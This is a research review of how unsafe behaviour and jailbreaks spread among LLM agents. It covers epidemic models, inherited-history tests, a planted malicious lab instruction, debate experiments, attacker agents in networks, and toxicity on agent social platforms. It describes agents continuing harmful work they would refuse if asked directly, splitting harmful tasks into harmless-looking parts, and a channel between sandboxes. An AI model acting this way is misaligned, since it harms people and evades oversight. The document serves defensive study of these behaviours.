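An agent may also start behaving unsafely without an attacker and then spread that behaviour to other agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an epidemic model of this, prompted by reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through message boards that July. The model has three processes: mutation, in which an agent turns to an unsafe strategy unprompted during ordinary work; contagion, in which another agent adopts the strategy; and recovery, in which an affected agent returns to safe behaviour.

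Even rare mutations are likely to occur somewhere in a large system. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a mutation, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mutation in 10,000 decisions is 63%. Each affected agent then spreads the strategy to an average of R₀ = dq others, where d is the number of agents it passes its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the strategy. When agents are paired at random, d is 1/(2γ) and q is β, which gives the same reproduction number as in *Agent Smith*.

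The experiments tested one handover at a time. Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated office and technical tasks, such as processing medical data, issuing refunds and shutting down a model. In each task, an agent could use its tools either to finish the job safely or to commit a specific violation. A protected log recorded what the agent did, so the results don't depend on a judge model's assessment of the conversation.

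Each model received every task in three forms: a legitimate request, a direct harmful request, and a history in which the same harmful request was already being carried out, with an instruction to continue. A Qwen model with weakened safety training had written these histories in advance. The figures measure how often the tested model itself committed the violation.

| Model | Legitimate request | Direct harmful request | Harmful work already under way |
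|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The Qwen row is a special case because the tested model came from the same source as the one that wrote the histories, which explains why it complied with nearly everything. When the work was already under way, nine tasks changed from safe to harmful with DeepSeek and seven with GLM-5.3, and none changed the other way with either model. Results this one-sided are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for GLM-5.3 Flash is weaker, because seven tasks changed for the worse and one for the better. Two further tests, which needed a different format for the history, gave similar results. One used another version of the DeepSeek model, and the other used a model that a third-party provider labelled as GPT-5.5, whose rate rose by 28 points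 across the 18 tasks with results in both conditions.

Wu and colleagues use the first column as a stand-in for mutation, but 20 tasks are far too few to measure a rare event. They note that a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The last column measures part of contagion, since it shows whether an agent acts on unsafe work that it receives. It doesn't show whether the agent would pass the work on, so it can't replace q. If it could, GLM-5.3 Flash would need to hand its work to an average of at least 2.5 agents for the problem to grow.

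Nobody measured recovery, although it matters as much as contagion in the model. A task without a violation could have ended in a safe solution, a refusal, a failed attempt or a timeout. In a follow-up test, the models received only the first part of the harmful history. DeepSeek committed no violations in 60 attempts, but it also solved none of the tasks safely. 22 attempts timed out and the rest ended without a result.

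The best evidence about what helps an agent recover is weak and comes from GLM-5.3 Flash. It finished the task safely in 7 of 20 attempts when it received about a quarter of the history, in 6 when it received about half, and in 1 when it received three quarters. Agents may recover more easily when they inherit less of a bad history. All six of the model's violations in this test came from histories that ended with a complete action rather than with unfinished reasoning. Wu and colleagues recommend, without having tested either measure, that an agent taking over work should check every consequential action against its current permissions, and that training should include examples of agents correcting themselves midway.

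The study also looked at how agents with separate tasks could come into contact. In one widely used testing tool, two supposedly separate environments could exchange information over a default network once the researchers supplied the address. Turning off the network closed the channel. The study did not show that an agent would have found this channel, and none of its experiments followed an unsafe strategy from its origin through several agents.

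Such slow processes have received little attention. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and by how quickly the threat acts. Some papers fell into more than one category, so there were 144 classifications in total. Only nine of these were for threats that build up across sessions or lie dormant in a model and that affect multi-agent coordination, supply chains or governance. Chu found no benchmark for such slow threats in any part of the system.

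### Requests from people and from peers

The comparison between direct requests and inherited work suggests that models will carry out some harmful tasks when continuing another agent's work, even though they refuse the same tasks when asked directly.

It is less clear that the other agent's identity is the reason. The tested model received the history as its own previous activity, so it may have treated the work as something it had started. The history also contained reasoning, accurate information about the task and, in the main test, an action ready to carry out, any of which could have made the model more willing to continue. Sending the same words once from a person and once from another agent would isolate the effect of the sender. Either way, a test that only asks a model directly for something harmful will overestimate how safely it behaves in a team.

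Mia and colleagues found a related blind spot when they tested defences on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. An agent could give a safe final answer even though its plans, memory or tool use had already become unsafe. Another agent that reads the memory or receives the plan may never see the safe answer.

### The price of resistance

Making agents more suspicious of each other is an obvious protection, but it may make them work together less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Shortly after work began, they sent one agent a malicious instruction that would lead to equipment being destroyed. They never sent it to the manager, whose authority would have helped it spread, or to the agent that operated the laboratory robot, which would probably have obeyed without passing it on.

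The researchers compared two kinds of defence, a general safety instruction and a "vaccine", which is a false memory of having handled a different malicious message safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the spread, for example by warning other agents. The agents ran on five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence.

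| Defence | Simulations without the harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each percentage is based on 180 simulations. The active vaccine cut the number of harmful outcomes from 42 to 18, a clear improvement, but it did better than the active instruction in only four simulations. That is too few to support the paper's recommendation of active vaccines over the alternatives. More than half of the improvement came from one weak model, GPT-4o mini, which avoided the harmful outcome in 50% of simulations without a defence and 86% with the active vaccine. The passive vaccine didn't help that model.

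To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, Peigné and colleagues gave individual agents harmless but unusual instructions in 5,400 trials and recorded how often they complied. The defences tended to reduce compliance, and for some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative. The size of the effect varied between models, and the researchers describe the trade-off between safety and cooperation as potential rather than certain. The trials covered only unusual instructions, so an agent that questions them may still do its routine work well. Nobody measured whether the defended teams produced worse chemistry.

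*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists secure coordination without a loss of efficiency among the field's unsolved problems. Changing the system around the agents may reduce efficiency less than making each agent more suspicious. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four architectural defences cut the success rate of 14 kinds of injection in a six-agent system from 31.2% to 4.2%. Deciding whether these defences are worth using would also require knowing how many harmless messages they blocked.

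The epidemic model suggests another way to reduce the drawbacks of the defences, which is to protect only some of the agents. In the worked example with a recovery rate of 0.1, each early carrier infects four others. If three quarters of the agents were immune, each carrier would infect only one, and the infection could no longer grow. The remaining quarter could stay as trusting as before. Peigné and colleagues gave every defence to all seven agents, so they didn't test a partly protected team. In a laboratory with fixed roles, which agents are protected would probably matter more than how many, and the agent that operates the robot would be a sensible one to protect first.

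## Are several models discussing a request safer than one answering alone?

Discussion between models can spread refusals as well as jailbreaks. If one agent drafts a harmful answer, a second may flag the harm, and the first may then withdraw the draft. Agents also tend to adjust their answers towards each other's, so a safer agent could make a less safe one more likely to refuse.

The same tendency can make a group less safe, because an agent that would have refused alone may comply when the others answer. Agents can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so that none of them receives a request it would refuse. An agent may also treat another agent's partial answer as permission to continue. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, models often continued harmful work that they had refused when asked directly.

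### How multi-agent debate works

Researchers developed multi-agent debate mainly to make models' answers more accurate, and later tried it as a safety measure. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the request without access to the other answers.
2. The software copies every answer into the other agents' contexts, and each agent writes an updated answer.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
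4. The agents' last answers either stand separately, go to a vote, or go to a judge model that combines them into one.

The agents in a "debate" don't have to take opposite sides, and often they do little more than revise their answers after reading each other's. A fair test therefore compares debate with self-revision, in which a single model rereads and revises its own answer. Both methods give a model several attempts, so if debate does better, the improvement probably comes from the other agents.

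### Safer and less safe partners in 2024

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They used three versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, the safety-trained chat model, and an "uncensored" model whose further training had undone much of its safety training. They also used OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents answered 100 questions that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models. Some agents had instructions to be harmless, and others had prompts that made harmful answers more likely. A classifier scored the offensiveness of each answer between 0 and 1.

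The table shows the scores of an uncensored Llama agent with a harmful prompt.

| Partner | First answer | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-reflection) | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Safety-trained Llama, harmless instructions | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmless instructions | 0.621 | 0.435 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful prompt | 0.619 | 0.519 to 0.532 |

Discussion with a harmless partner reduced the score by about twice as much as self-reflection did. Discussion with a harmful partner had no clear advantage over self-reflection, so the benefit came from the partner being harmless rather than from discussion itself. With text-davinci-003, discussion without a harmless partner was much worse than no discussion. When a neutral agent talked to a harmful one, the neutral agent's score rose from 0.198 to 0.671 and the harmful agent's from 0.672 to 0.826.

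The safer partner, a safety-trained Llama, also became somewhat more offensive. Its score rose from 0.279 to 0.358 in discussion with the harmful agent, and by a similar amount, from 0.270 to 0.356, with the base model, which had no harmful prompt. Chern and colleagues don't report how the safety-trained model scored after revising its answers alone, so the harmful partner may not have caused the increase. Some of it could be toxicity echo, since an agent in a debate often refers to what its partner wrote. The scores also measure offensive language, not whether the model complied with harmful requests.

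### Newer tests disagree

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) measured unsafe answers more directly. One trio of agents ran on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and another on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Each trio debated harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench for three rounds, and the guard model Llama Guard labelled every answer.

Besides debate among equals, the researchers tried two versions with extra roles. In one, a "devil" objected to an agent's answer and an "angel" supported it, whether or not the answer was safe. In the other, a questioner running on GPT-4o-mini asked the agents for evidence and pointed out gaps in their reasoning. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

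| Method | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| One answer without revision | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% |
| Debate among equals | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written principles | 15.4% | 8.3% |

Debate among equals did better than self-revision by 4.1 and 2.3 percentage points. These figures include the first round, before any agent had read another's answer, so the advantage was probably larger by the end. The effect also varied by model. Mistral, the least safe model in the first trio, gave unsafe answers 37.2% of the time in debate and 48.5% when revising alone. Llama, the safest, gave them slightly more often in debate (21.3%) than when revising alone (19.1%). Some of Llama's and Phi's answers went from safe to unsafe as the agents responded to each other.

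The last row weakens the case for debate, because on HarmBench a single model that checked its answers against written principles did better than any of the three kinds of debate. But on CoSafe, a benchmark with harmful requests that depend on earlier dialogue, the single model did worse than debate with a questioner (8.1% and 11.2% unsafe, against 4.5% and 5.8%).

Asad and colleagues obtained their lowest HarmBench rates, 3.6% and 0.2%, by adding a memory of past failures to a debate that included a questioner. The software turned these failures into rules and rejected matching requests before any agent answered. Such a filter could also protect a single model, so these rates are weak evidence that discussion itself improves safety.

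Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly also became safer from round to round when they debated each other. The open-weight model GPT-OSS avoided unsafe answers but rarely engaged with its partners' unsafe ones, so a safe participant doesn't necessarily correct the others.

Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, found that debate made answers more harmful, the opposite of the effect in *RedDebate*. GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.22 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when they answered alone, while the final answers of four debate systems averaged between 1.59 and 2.62. The debating agents had roles such as critic or devil, whereas the single agent was an ordinary assistant, so the roles may explain part of the increase. The models also had little room to improve because they already scored close to the minimum alone, whereas the small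 models in *RedDebate* started out giving unsafe answers about 40% of the time. Debate may reduce unsafe answers from models that often give them but increase them in models that rarely do.

### Giving in to the majority

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would repeat a wrong answer after everyone else had given it. They did so in about 32% of the trials in which the others answered wrongly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts his experiment by showing a model the same wrong answer from seven other participants before it answers.

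Models often give in to a majority even when their peers aren't unanimous. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on questions they could answer correctly alone. When most peers gave a wrong answer and one dissented, the models switched to the wrong answer on 15.3% of general exam questions, 46.0% of difficult science questions and 54.9% of short factual questions. Conformity also varies greatly between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority, compared with 90% on a Llama model.

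These experiments used factual questions, so they don't show how often a model would abandon a refusal. They do suggest that agreement in a group can be poor evidence that the models reached the same judgement separately. Ko and Geiping also found that agents' positions can converge in long debates.

Conformity isn't always harmful. In the 2024 experiment, the harmful agents improved by moving towards their safer partners. *Conformity Mitigations* describes remedies for conformity as a trade-off between resistance and receptivity, so an agent that becomes better at ignoring bad advice is likely to ignore more good advice as well.

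### One failure after another

In an early study, *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) altered the instructions of three multi-agent systems to encourage harmful answers. Once one agent complied, others often followed. Agents also broke harmful actions into milder subtasks, which made it easier for other agents to take part.

With similar alterations, GPT-3.5 gave fully harmful answers to 15% of the requests when it worked alone. Systems of two, five and seven agents running on the same model did so for 29%, 32% and 40%. Tian and colleagues conclude that the risk grows with the number of agents. But each system also had its own roles and procedures, which could explain the increase. A proper test would add agents to one system and keep everything else the same.

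The seven-agent system simulated a software company, and the effect of altering a single agent depended on that agent's job. With an altered product chief, the company failed to refuse 81% of the requests, but with an altered reviewer it refused all of them. Tian and colleagues attribute such differences to rank. The agents also worked in sequence, so a chief's messages could influence every later step, while a reviewer joined after most of the work was done.

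### The shape of the network

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how the connections between agents affect the spread of bad content. They describe a group as a directed graph, in which a link from one agent to another means that the first sends its answers to the second. All agents first answer alone. In each later turn, every agent answers again after receiving its own previous answer and the latest answers from the agents that send to it.

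In the main experiments, six agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One of them, the attacker, had instructions to spread false answers. The table shows the other five agents' average accuracy in the first and tenth turns.

| Shape | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
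| Tree | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |
| Everyone linked | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |

The chain held up best on facts and commonsense questions, and the star, with the attacker at its centre, did worst. Without an attacker, tenth-turn accuracy on facts was between 91.8% and 93.7% in every shape, so the attacker caused most of the decline.

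Yu and colleagues conclude that groups with fewer links are safer, but their results don't fit this rule well. The fully linked group did better than the ring, tree and star on facts, and best of all on maths. The "star" also seems to have had links between neighbouring outer agents, because the published measures of its structure match a wheel rather than a plain star. Each outer agent would then have read the attacker at the centre and only two others, whereas an agent linked to everyone could compare the attacker's answer with four honest ones. This difference may explain the star's poor result, but tests with the attacker in other positions don't clearly support that explanation. In the chain, moving the attacker from the end to second place gave it a second direct reader, yet the others' final accuracy on commonsense questions was slightly higher.

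The choice of model mattered more than the shape of the network. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on facts fell from 76–79% to 29% in the chain and 9% in the star. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the agents must often have adopted the attacker's false answers.

Yu and colleagues also had the attacker argue for prejudiced statements. The other GPT-4o-mini agents still recognised at least 99.8% of these as biased in the last turn, whatever the group's shape. In the fully linked group, they also influenced the attacker, which correctly identified 4.7% of the statements at first and 22.8% later. The researchers call this resistance "aggregation safety" and write that other models behave similarly, but results in their appendix contradict that claim. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70%, and the three shapes tested with this model ended within 4 percentage points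 of each other.

The test of harmful content used only one network shape, a fully linked group with five attackers and one ordinary agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ordinary agent's average toxicity score was 0.097, compared with 0.920 for the attackers. Its low score may partly reflect confusion about the task rather than resistance, because in a printed transcript it asks what the user's question is and then mostly praises teamwork and ethics. The ranking of networks applies to false facts and may not apply to jailbreaks, because the other shapes were not tested with harmful content.

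### When a group is safer than its members

Suppose three agents each have a chance p of answering a harmful request and decide independently. The chance that the group answers is p³ if all three must agree to answer, 3p² − 2p³ if a majority must agree, and 1 − (1 − p)³ if one willing agent is enough.

| When the group answers | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.8% | 21.6% |
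| At least two agree | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| One is willing | 48.8% | 93.6% |

A group of models is safer when its members judge independently, most of them are safe, and any one of them can refuse for the whole group. This veto can make the group safer than its individual members even if most of them are unsafe. Without it, a majority vote helps only if each member is more likely to refuse than to answer.

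It is hard to make models' errors independent. Asad and colleagues had each model in their second trio answer every request three times, without any discussion. On average, 42.8% of the answers were unsafe. If the errors had been independent, all three answers would have been unsafe for about 8% of requests, but the actual figure was 32.4%. The same model evidently failed repeatedly on some requests, so copies of one model provide much less protection than their number suggests. Different models may make more varied errors, but discussion can make their answers more alike. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) addresses this danger in groups that vote on safety. Recording each agent's decision before the discussion would at least preserve the first judgements.

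The evidence on whether a safer majority protects a group is indirect. The 2024 experiment showed that one safer partner can help, but it tested pairs, which can't have a safer majority. In some *NetSafe* tests, honest agents outnumbered attackers four to two, yet the fully linked group's accuracy on facts still fell to 58.5%, compared with 80.4% with one attacker. A majority offers little protection if its members give in to a persistent minority. None of these debate studies varied the number of safe agents while keeping the models, roles and harmful requests the same.

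None of the debate studies gave an agent a real veto either. In the consulting teams simulated by Shen and colleagues, agents that refused only lost contact with those that carried on. The repeated answers from Asad and colleagues are the closest approximation to a veto. If one safe answer had been enough to stop the group, 32.4% of requests would have had a harmful result with three answers per request, and 29.7% with five. These figures assume that the software could reliably recognise the safe answer.

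A veto also has drawbacks. If each of three agents wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the group would refuse about 14% of them. An attacker who controlled one agent could block all of the group's work. A useful test would give the same agents the same harmful and harmless requests under a veto, under a majority vote and alone, and count the harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

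## What happens when thousands of models post and reply to each other?

In most experiments with pairs and teams, a researcher decides which agents talk to each other and what they discuss. On a social platform for agents, each agent picks the posts it answers, and thousands of agents may do so for months. Such platforms supply far more data than an experiment, but nobody randomly assigns agents to hostile or friendly threads. If toxic replies tend to follow toxic posts, one agent may have influenced another, or agents with similar instructions may have joined the same threads.

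### Toxic posts and toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai opened in 2023. A person describes an agent's personality and interests, and the agent then posts, comments, likes and follows by itself. In January 2026, *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* reported an audit of about 8 million English texts from a collection covering some 75,000 agents. Most of the agents ran on older models. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 35%, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%.

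The researchers couldn't observe what an agent had read. They tried to infer it from the accounts the agent followed, but these had no meaningful connection with the posts it liked or commented on. They therefore counted a post as a stimulus only if the agent commented on it, and treated the comment as the response. They classed a text as toxic if its Detoxify score was above the 90th percentile, so the audit can't show how toxic Chirper.ai is overall. They say a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave the same findings.

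They calculated two rates for each agent:

- influence-driven rate = toxic replies to toxic posts ÷ toxic posts the agent commented on;
- spontaneous rate = toxic replies to non-toxic posts ÷ all of the agent's toxic replies.

Suppose an agent comments on 20 toxic posts and 80 non-toxic ones, and 4 of its comments on the toxic posts and 8 of its comments on the non-toxic posts are toxic. Its influence-driven rate is 4/20, or 20%, and its spontaneous rate is 8/12, or 67%. These rates can't be compared, because the first measures how often the agent responds to toxic posts with toxicity, and the second measures the share of its toxic comments that appear on non-toxic posts. An agent whose only toxic comment was on a non-toxic post would have a spontaneous rate of 100%, however many comments it had written. The useful comparison for the 20% is how often the agent's comments on non-toxic posts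 are toxic, which is 8/80, or 10%, but the audit doesn't include that rate.

The two rates had a strong negative correlation across agents (−0.814). The researchers conclude that some agents react to toxic surroundings while others are toxic without provocation. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, though, because every toxic reply to a toxic post raises the influence-driven rate and lowers the spontaneous one. If an agent's only toxic comment answers a toxic post, its spontaneous rate is 0 and its influence-driven rate is above 0. If the comment answers any other post, the spontaneous rate is 100% and the influence-driven rate is 0. Such agents would produce a negative correlation even if chance alone decided where each toxic comment appeared. The paper charts how the two rates vary between agents but doesn't give their averages.

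### More comments, more chances

The audit's main claim is that repeated exposure makes agents more likely to respond toxically. The evidence is a curve of the probability that an agent has written a toxic comment, which rises with the number of posts it has commented on and reaches 1 at about 150 posts. But every exposure in this count is also a comment, and every comment is another chance to be toxic. If each comment has the same independent probability p of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic comment after n comments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, it rises quickly:

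| Comments | Probability of at least one toxic comment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

A value of 10% is realistic because the threshold labels a tenth of all texts as toxic. The curve should therefore climb towards 1 even on a platform where no agent ever influenced another. If exposure changed the agents, an agent's fiftieth comment should be more likely to be toxic than its fifth, given similar posts. The researchers leave it to later work to determine whether toxicity escalates or fades over time.

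The same problem affects their attempt to predict which agents become toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent had commented on predicted with about 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic reply. Guessing "yes" for every agent would have been right 61% of the time. However, an agent that comments on many toxic posts usually comments on many posts of every kind. The number of toxic posts an agent answered correlated at 0.749 with the number of toxic replies it wrote to them, and the correlation for non-toxic posts was almost the same (0.745). The total number of comments might have predicted toxicity just as well, but the researchers didn't test it.

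It is harder to dismiss the finding that agents were more likely to have written a toxic comment after answering a given number of toxic posts than after answering the same number of non-toxic ones. Having more chances to comment could explain even this if the calculation includes an agent's comments on other posts, because an agent that has answered 20 toxic posts has probably answered many others too. The paper doesn't make clear whether those comments are included. Posts in the top 5% for toxicity had no clearly larger effect than those in the next 5%, but this isn't evidence against influence, because a higher Detoxify score doesn't mean worse abuse.

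Even if toxic replies really are more common under toxic posts, the agents' persona prompts could be the reason. An agent described as a hostile loudmouth may both seek out hostile threads and write hostile comments. Suppose that such agents write a tenth of all comments, and that no agent's tone depends on the post it answers:

| | Hostile agents | Mild agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments | 10% | 90% | 100% |
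| Share of their comments that answer toxic posts | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Toxic share of comments on toxic posts | 50% | 5% | 29% |
| Toxic share of comments on other posts | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |

No agent in the example reacts to anything, but in the last column toxic posts seem to make toxic replies nearly four times as likely.

The researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each persona description was meant to be toxic, and found that about 68% of the agents with toxic replies had no explicit instruction to be toxic. The personas could still explain the toxicity. The judge's instructions listed hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content, and 61% of the descriptions it flagged were sexual. It might not flag "A bitter critic who respects nobody", even though an agent with that description could produce plenty of insults. The researchers also don't report how many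 of the agents without toxic replies had toxic descriptions, so there is no baseline for the other 32%. And because a tenth of all texts were labelled toxic, a mild agent that comments often will probably cross the threshold eventually.

Comparing each agent's replies to toxic posts with its own replies to other posts would remove the effect of a fixed persona, but the subject of the thread could still affect the replies. The paired runs of Wang and colleagues differ only in one speaker's instructions, so they are stronger evidence of influence than millions of observed comments.

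### Followers and attention

If hostile agents seek each other's company, they might also follow each other. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) tested this with 7 million posts that 32,000 agents wrote on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. Using Perspective API with a threshold of 0.5, it found that 31% of agents had published at least one toxic post. That is about half the 61% in the January audit, but the audit counted comments instead of posts and used a different classifier and threshold.

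Toxic agents followed each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Hashemi and Macy measured this with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 if toxicity has no bearing on who follows whom and 1 if agents follow only their own kind. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of people on Twitter. When they compared only agents that had at least four toxic posts with agents that had none, the coefficient rose to 0.100, still about half the human figures of 0.200 and 0.228. This is some evidence that hostile agents don't form their own groups, but it isn't strong evidence against the persona explanation, because the January audit found that the agents' follows had little relation to their comments.

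Over a year, an agent's posts became about six times more similar to those of the agents it was connected to, even among agents that had started without a description. Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with social influence, but they call their study descriptive rather than causal. A platform-wide change in style would also make connected agents' posts more alike, and there are signs of one, since the posts became easier for a commercial detector to identify as machine-written over time.

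Of the 9,813 agents with a toxic post, 80% received slightly more likes, views and comments on their other posts than on their toxic ones. The remaining 20% received far more engagement on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that these agents could act as "super-spreaders". Some of them may be in this group by chance, because an agent with only one toxic post would be included if that post happened to be popular. Repeating the comparison with agents that have many toxic posts would show whether the pattern holds.

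The researchers also tested a remedy by asking 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again, and telling half of them to consider the possible harm first. That half was 43% less willing to share the post. The experiment measured only what the agents said they would do, so it doesn't show that the reminder would make their actual posts less toxic.

### A simulated forum that was more toxic than the original

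In a simulation, researchers can know every agent's instructions, which they usually can't on a live platform. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like forum for people. They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with 30 separate months of real Voat data. The average toxicity score, measured with ToxiGen-RoBERTa, was 0.143 in the simulation (99% confidence interval 0.135 to 0.151) and 0.119 on Voat (0.108 to 0.129).

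The agents were more toxic than people partly because of how they were set up. The researchers chose Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety restrictions, because ordinary chat models tend to be too polite for a realistic forum. They also gave every agent a right-of-centre political position and one of three levels of toxicity. The lowest level went to 80% of the agents and the highest, "moderately" toxic, to 5%. In a separate ten-day version with neutral personas, average toxicity was 46.7% lower. Removing only the political positions made little difference.

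Simulated opening posts were also more toxic than real ones, averaging 0.116 against 0.031, while simulated comments were less toxic, averaging 0.161 against roughly 0.2. If the simulated opening posts had been as mild as Voat's, the simulation's overall average would have been about 0.11, slightly lower than Voat's. Real users seem to be hostile mostly in replies, but the agents were already hostile in their opening posts, which they wrote from their instructions and not in reply to anyone.

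Toxicity didn't increase with depth inside the simulated threads once the researchers allowed for the difference between posts and comments. But the design made escalation unlikely. Agents had no memory of earlier encounters and could read at most three previous messages in a thread, and threads averaged only about one and a half comments. The result shows that a forum can be toxic without toxicity spreading from one agent to another, but the simulation didn't test long arguments between agents that remember each other.

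### Hostility on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and soon had more than 100,000 agents. They post in communities, comment and vote, as people do on Reddit. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on its owner's computer. The program regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and carries it out. From early February, the interval was set at 30 minutes.

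*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. They contained little real conversation. In 85.6% of the conversations, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of the agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads. Abuse that needs several turns to develop would therefore have had few opportunities to occur.

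To measure harmful content, they started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled. They then used software to label about 2.5 million posts and comments by matching each one to the most similar labelled examples. "Toxic" covers insults, harassment and hate speech, "manipulative" covers tactics such as appeals to fear, and "malicious" covers scams and other illegal acts. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is the second divided by the first.

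| Label | Share of all texts | Comments with this label that answer a post with the same label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.6 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

Toxic comments were strongly associated with toxic posts, although Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that toxicity often comes from the commenting agent and not from the post. They base this on the finding that only 29.8% of toxic comments replied to toxic posts. That share is almost ten times the roughly 3% expected if toxic comments were spread at random, assuming that toxic posts attract an average number of comments. The association was much stronger than for any other label.

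The association may be due to influence or to the subject being discussed, since 36% of texts about politics were toxic, compared with 0.5% of texts about technology. Quoting may also add to it, because a comment that quotes a toxic post will resemble the same labelled examples as the post.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar association with a different method. A small OpenAI model judged whether each text was openly hostile to another agent. Hostile comments made up 3.6% of comments under non-hostile posts and 13.7% under hostile posts. When the first comment was hostile, the share of hostile replies rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but they don't compare threads on the same subject, so a divisive subject could have made both the posts and the comments hostile.

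They also say the agents tend to withdraw from conflict, citing the fact that most hostile comments received no reply and most of the replies were neutral. But most comments of any kind on Moltbook received no reply, so the lack of replies to hostile comments would be evidence of restraint only if friendly comments received replies more often.

Ten of the 30,528 accounts in the labelled data wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious texts, and such texts made up more than 90% of the output of two of them. When a few accounts produce harmful texts this consistently, their instructions are a more likely cause than gradual exposure to other accounts. On Chirper.ai, by contrast, most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents.

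### Do agents enforce norms on each other?

Three studies of Moltbook disagree about whether its agents police each other's behaviour. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from the platform's early days. About 18% of the posts contained instructions, and these drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did. Insults were rare for both kinds of post. Manik and Wang interpret the warnings as a simple form of social regulation.

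Their method makes this interpretation uncertain. They counted a post as containing instructions if it included words such as "run", "use" or "should", and a comment as a warning if it included words such as "unsafe" or "risky". A friendly exchange about computer security could easily meet both conditions. They show the size of the difference only in a chart, and they have no data on whether any agent took a warning into account.

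Feng and colleagues studied how agents reacted to a flood of automated posts for trading a token called mbc-20. These made up 57% of all posts in the first month, including 356,389 on 9 February. Agents in communities unrelated to trading published 886 posts about the flood, and 305 of these were complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the flood hadn't reached. The researchers interpret this as agents defending norms beyond their own community.

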